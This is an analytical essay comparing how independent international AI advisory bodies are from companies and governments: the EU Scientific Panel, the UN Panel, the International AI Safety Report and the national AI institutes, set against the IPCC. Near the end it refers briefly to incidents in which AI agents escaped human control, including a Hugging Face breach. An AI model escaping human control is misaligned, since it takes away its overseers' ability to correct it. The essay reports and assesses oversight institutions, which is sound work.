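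In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change, relying mainly on IPCC reports for the science. The court treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal that governments had agreed under the Paris Agreement, and found that states must take diligent action to prevent significant harm to the climate. The opinion is not binding, but it interprets binding treaties and customary law. It helped that governments approve the IPCC's summaries, which makes the findings hard for them to dismiss.

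Scientists on the AI bodies cannot count on a similar route soon. The court's opinion came 35 years after the first IPCC assessment, and there is no global AI treaty for judges to interpret using the UN Panel's work. National courts could move sooner. For example, a judge in a negligence case against an AI company might use the International AI Safety Report as evidence of which risks the company should have foreseen.

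### Proposals for an international monitoring body

Finland and Norway lead an initiative for a new international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU backs the initiative, and Canada has also made a proposal.

A monitoring body that only collected public evidence and published warnings would have much the same powers as the UN Panel, though it might work faster. To investigate an incident that a company had kept quiet, it would need a right to see internal records or test unreleased models. It could get this right through voluntary agreements, like those of the AI institutes, or through a treaty under which governments required companies to cooperate.

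A treaty can attach serious consequences to inspectors' findings, as it does in nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites under agreements with individual states. The inspectors cannot shut down a reactor, but if they find that a state has broken its obligations, the agency's board reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An AI body with similar powers would have more binding effect than any existing international panel.

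The main obstacle is the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Uuk reports that the US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and that President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". Without American agreement, a new body could still publish warnings and test any openly released model, but it would have no right to enter the American laboratories where this summer's incidents began.

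## From whom each body is independent

Scientists who advise on AI can come under pressure from AI companies, which employ many of the experts and hold much of the evidence, and from governments, which appoint the advisers and pay for their work. Advisers may be independent of one but not the other. For example, the staff of an AI institute may have no ties to OpenAI but still have to follow a minister's orders.

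Outsiders can influence a body by choosing its members, setting its agenda, providing its staff and money, or controlling what it publishes. Governments can do all four. Companies have influence mainly through a body's members, because so many experts have worked for or with them.

### The rules on ties to AI companies

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, members of the EU Scientific Panel may not work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The quoted clause may explain why all such jobs and contracts are banned, or it may limit the ban to those that could bias the expert. The Commission's call for applicants omitted the clause and ruled out any employment or contract with a provider, from the application to the end of the term. Taken literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, so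 the Commission presumably still has to apply some version of that limit.

Applicants also had to declare their jobs, consultancies, advisory roles and research funding in the field over the previous five years, including funding that went to their research organisation. They had to list any current investment of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the field, and any relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. Commission officials decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict, and if it does, they can reject the applicant or keep the member out of particular meetings, drafting work or votes.

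The UN General Assembly requires candidates for the UN Panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep this information up to date. But its resolution bars only UN employees from joining. A Google engineer could therefore join the UN Panel without leaving Google, but would have to resign to join the EU Scientific Panel.

Governments can also nominate people from industry to advise on the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*, which uses the report's earlier name, lists Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony Group, as Japan's nominee.

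The AI institutes' staff are public employees, but some came from the companies whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute. A company that dislikes an institute's evaluation can also refuse to share its next model.

### How the EU rule applies to actual members

Some members of the EU Scientific Panel work for organisations that test models for developers. Charlotte Stix is head of AI governance at Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before their release. The EU rule covers an expert's own job and contracts but does not mention contracts between the expert's employer and a provider. Stix can therefore serve even if Apollo has such contracts, though she would have to declare any support it received. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, is a harder case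 because he co-founded Apollo, and a founder usually has more to lose than an employee if a client leaves.

Other members used to work for a provider. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, less than a year before applications opened, and Jacob Hilton is a former OpenAI researcher. The rule allows both to serve because it covers only current ties. Former employees are not necessarily loyal to the company. Brundage said he was leaving partly to become more independent, and in 2024 Hilton signed an open letter demanding that AI companies let their staff warn the public about risks. Shares are a more lasting problem, because a former employee who keeps them profits when the company does well.

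The European Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest with their biographies, so outsiders can look up these ties. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on scientific panel of experts* asked for publication within two weeks, but the final regulation requires it only "without undue delay". The regulation also does not require officials to publish their decisions on conflicts, so a reader may learn that a member has a tie to OpenAI but not whether that member must stay out of discussions about OpenAI. The IPCC can keep an author with a conflict of interest if the author's contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable, but it must publish its decision and the reasons.

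### Whether experts with industry ties should serve

*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) to the Commission, argues for excluding experts with conflicts of interest from the panel. Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan, who wrote the letter, argue that AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. In their view, officials cannot manage conflicts of interest in such a field and have to eliminate them. They suggest that experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead.

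They also give a legal reason. If an expert who advised on a decision has a conflict of interest, the company affected can challenge it in court. In March 2024 the EU's highest court sided with D&A Pharma, a drug company that had questioned the impartiality of experts advising the European Medicines Agency. OpenAI or Anthropic could try the same argument against a measure that began with a qualified alert.

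Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, takes the opposite view in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He writes that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry, through research grants, policy work or contracts to look for flaws in models. He thinks this is acceptable if enough other members have no such ties and the group as a whole is impartial. He also wants members with direct experience of finding dangerous capabilities in advanced models, and few people can get that experience without a developer's cooperation.

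Zenner is right about membership, since a panel without professional evaluators would be worse at judging the companies' claims. ICCL's argument is stronger for individual cases, because someone whose employer tests models for OpenAI should not be the rapporteur on an alert about OpenAI. The Commission can already prevent this.

However, keeping members out of votes can make alerts harder to issue. If ten members had to sit out a vote on an OpenAI model, the alert would still need 31 votes, but from 50 people instead of 60. Unless the rules of procedure adjust for this, the panel would find it hardest to issue alerts about the companies with the most ties to experts.

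### What governments control

Governments have some hold over all five kinds of body.

| Body | Who chooses the people | Who sets the agenda | Who provides staff and money | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission | Mainly the AI Office; members can start their own tasks | European Commission | Secretariat, run by Commission staff |
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Members, within the resolution | UN Secretariat; voluntary donors | Members |
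| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international organisations nominate advisers; the chair leads the writers | Chair and writers | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Chair and writers |
| AI institutes | National governments | National governments | National governments | The institutes, under their governments |
| IPCC | Governments elect the bureau, which selects authors | Governments approve each report's outline | Mainly governments; authors are volunteers | Governments approve the summaries |

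### The Commission's hold over the EU Scientific Panel

The Commission appoints the EU Scientific Panel's members and decides whether to renew their terms. It also appoints the chair and vice-chair, on the members' recommendation, and assigns rapporteurs after consulting the chair. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the secretariat. Members can adopt or change their rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. The call for applicants also lets the Commission dismiss members who can no longer contribute effectively, which leaves it some discretion.

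The European Commission's pay rules give members of the Scientific Panel a financial reason to put the AI Office's requests ahead of their own alerts. Rapporteurs and contributors are entitled to payment for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The regulation provides no payment for work on an alert that members start themselves, although the Commission reimburses travel.

The secretariat must publish the experts' opinions and recommendations unless this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation does not define strategic interests. Officials might be tempted to use this exception if the experts criticised a European AI company that the Commission was supporting, or if the Commission was in trade talks with the United States. It is also unclear whether a qualified alert counts as an opinion that the secretariat must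 publish. Members who disagreed with a decision to keep something secret could not leak it without breaking the declaration of confidentiality they sign, for which the Commission can dismiss them.

Members do have two important protections. Under Article 68, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone". They can also start an alert without the Commission's permission. These protections work well when the experts want to criticise a company, as they did at their meeting with Henna Virkkunen in October. The protections are weaker when the experts want to criticise the AI Office, for example for closing an alert too quickly, because the Office helps decide whether the public hears about it.

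National governments influenced the membership too. Zenner writes that they pressed the Commission to add national quotas, and he doubts that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus can each supply an expert on the most advanced AI. The four-fifths rule reserves at least 48 seats for nationals of the European Economic Area, who hold 49 on the Commission's list. All 27 EU countries have at least one national on the list, as do Norway and Iceland, but Liechtenstein has none. The quotas narrow the Commission's choice but give governments no control over what members say once appointed.

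### Governments and the UN Panel

Governments appointed the UN Panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a General Assembly vote of 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Its representative called the UN Panel and the related Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the UN Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia. It saw a possible conflict of interest in the expert's close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one candidate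 without voting against the other 39.

Once appointed, members are fairly free, and their text does not need any government's approval. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the members are independent even of the UN, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). But Ressa, his co-chair, said the members had felt the influence of both governments and a field that industry heavily funds, and had to stay vigilant.

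According to the United Nations, Bengio told journalists in July that the members make no recommendations because these would politicise their work and damage their ability to provide evidence. Avoiding recommendations also makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to use the same report.

The members also have to agree among themselves. Ressa described the preliminary report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Seeking consensus can therefore soften a warning even when governments take no part in the discussion.

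Funding gives governments more influence. The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the UN Panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector. An AI company could therefore help pay for the scientists who assess its products, although the UN would have to disclose the gift. In June Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings, after one in Madrid had helped the members finish their first report.

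Governments could also let the UN Panel lapse when the General Assembly reviews its mandate, possibly at the 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due that year, so its members may be criticising powerful governments shortly before those governments decide the Panel's future. The United States cannot veto a General Assembly decision, but it could persuade others to vote with it or to withhold money.

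### The last word on the International AI Safety Report

Many of the advisers nominated to the International AI Safety Report work for governments. The UK government's list includes officials from Kenya and New Zealand. The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and his team of writers decide what to publish, and they can keep a finding even if an adviser from a ministry objects to it.

More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU, backed the 2026 edition. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second. It could not block publication or remove a passage, so the report lost some political support but its text did not change. US support matters because most of the leading developers are American.

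Britain has a different kind of influence. Its government commissioned the report and chose Bengio to lead it, and its AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat. The writers' control over the text protects it from changes by ministers, but the government could still stop funding the staff.

### How governments redirected the AI institutes

The AI institutes have the least protection from governments. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its staff would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle could make these changes without an act of Parliament because the institute was part of his department.

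The American change was more openly political. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also told the center to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which could put its staff in conflict with the AI Office.

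The new priorities soon affected the center's work. In July 2025 the White House asked for evaluations of whether Chinese models followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and when the center tested DeepSeek's models that year, it measured how often they repeated the party's claims. Even if those measurements are accurate, as they may well be, a government can bias an institute's work by choosing which models and risks the staff examine.

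The institutes have continued serious technical research since then. The British staff still study loss of control over AI and test new models such as Claude Mythos Preview. The international network of AI institutes also dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

### How governments approve the IPCC's summaries

The IPCC gives governments more control over its text than any of the international AI bodies does. Scientists write the full assessment, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report, so delegates can remove a true statement more easily than they can add a false one.

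In Berlin in April 2014, government delegates cut several figures and the related text from the IPCC's summary on mitigation, or limiting climate change, before approving it. The figures grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing rapidly in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Several developing countries objected. The 1992 climate convention placed most obligations on richer countries, and governments were already negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. A new classification could have become an argument for asking more of countries such as China and Brazil.

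The delegates also cut about three-quarters of the section on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter it summarized. Stavins saw a conflict of interest because some delegates were editing an assessment of negotiations in which they represented their countries. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers.

The deleted material remained in the full report, but that report runs to more than a thousand pages, and few ministers will search it for a figure missing from the summary. The summary did keep its central message that, to have a likely chance of keeping warming below 2°C, the world would generally have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40% to 70% between 2010 and 2050. Every government present had accepted this, which made it hard for any of them to dispute the science in Paris the following year.

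For climate change, this was probably a reasonable trade-off. The delegates removed information about who was responsible for rising emissions but kept the finding about how much the world as a whole had to cut them. But government approval has not secured lasting support. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC.

The same trade-off would be worse for AI. A useful warning about an AI model usually has to name the model and its developer, and most leading developers are in the United States or China. If the UN Panel's members had needed governments to approve their brief on the Hugging Face breach line by line, the American delegate could have objected to every sentence about OpenAI. Governments might then have approved the general statement that AI agents can escape human control but removed the details of the case that showed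 it.
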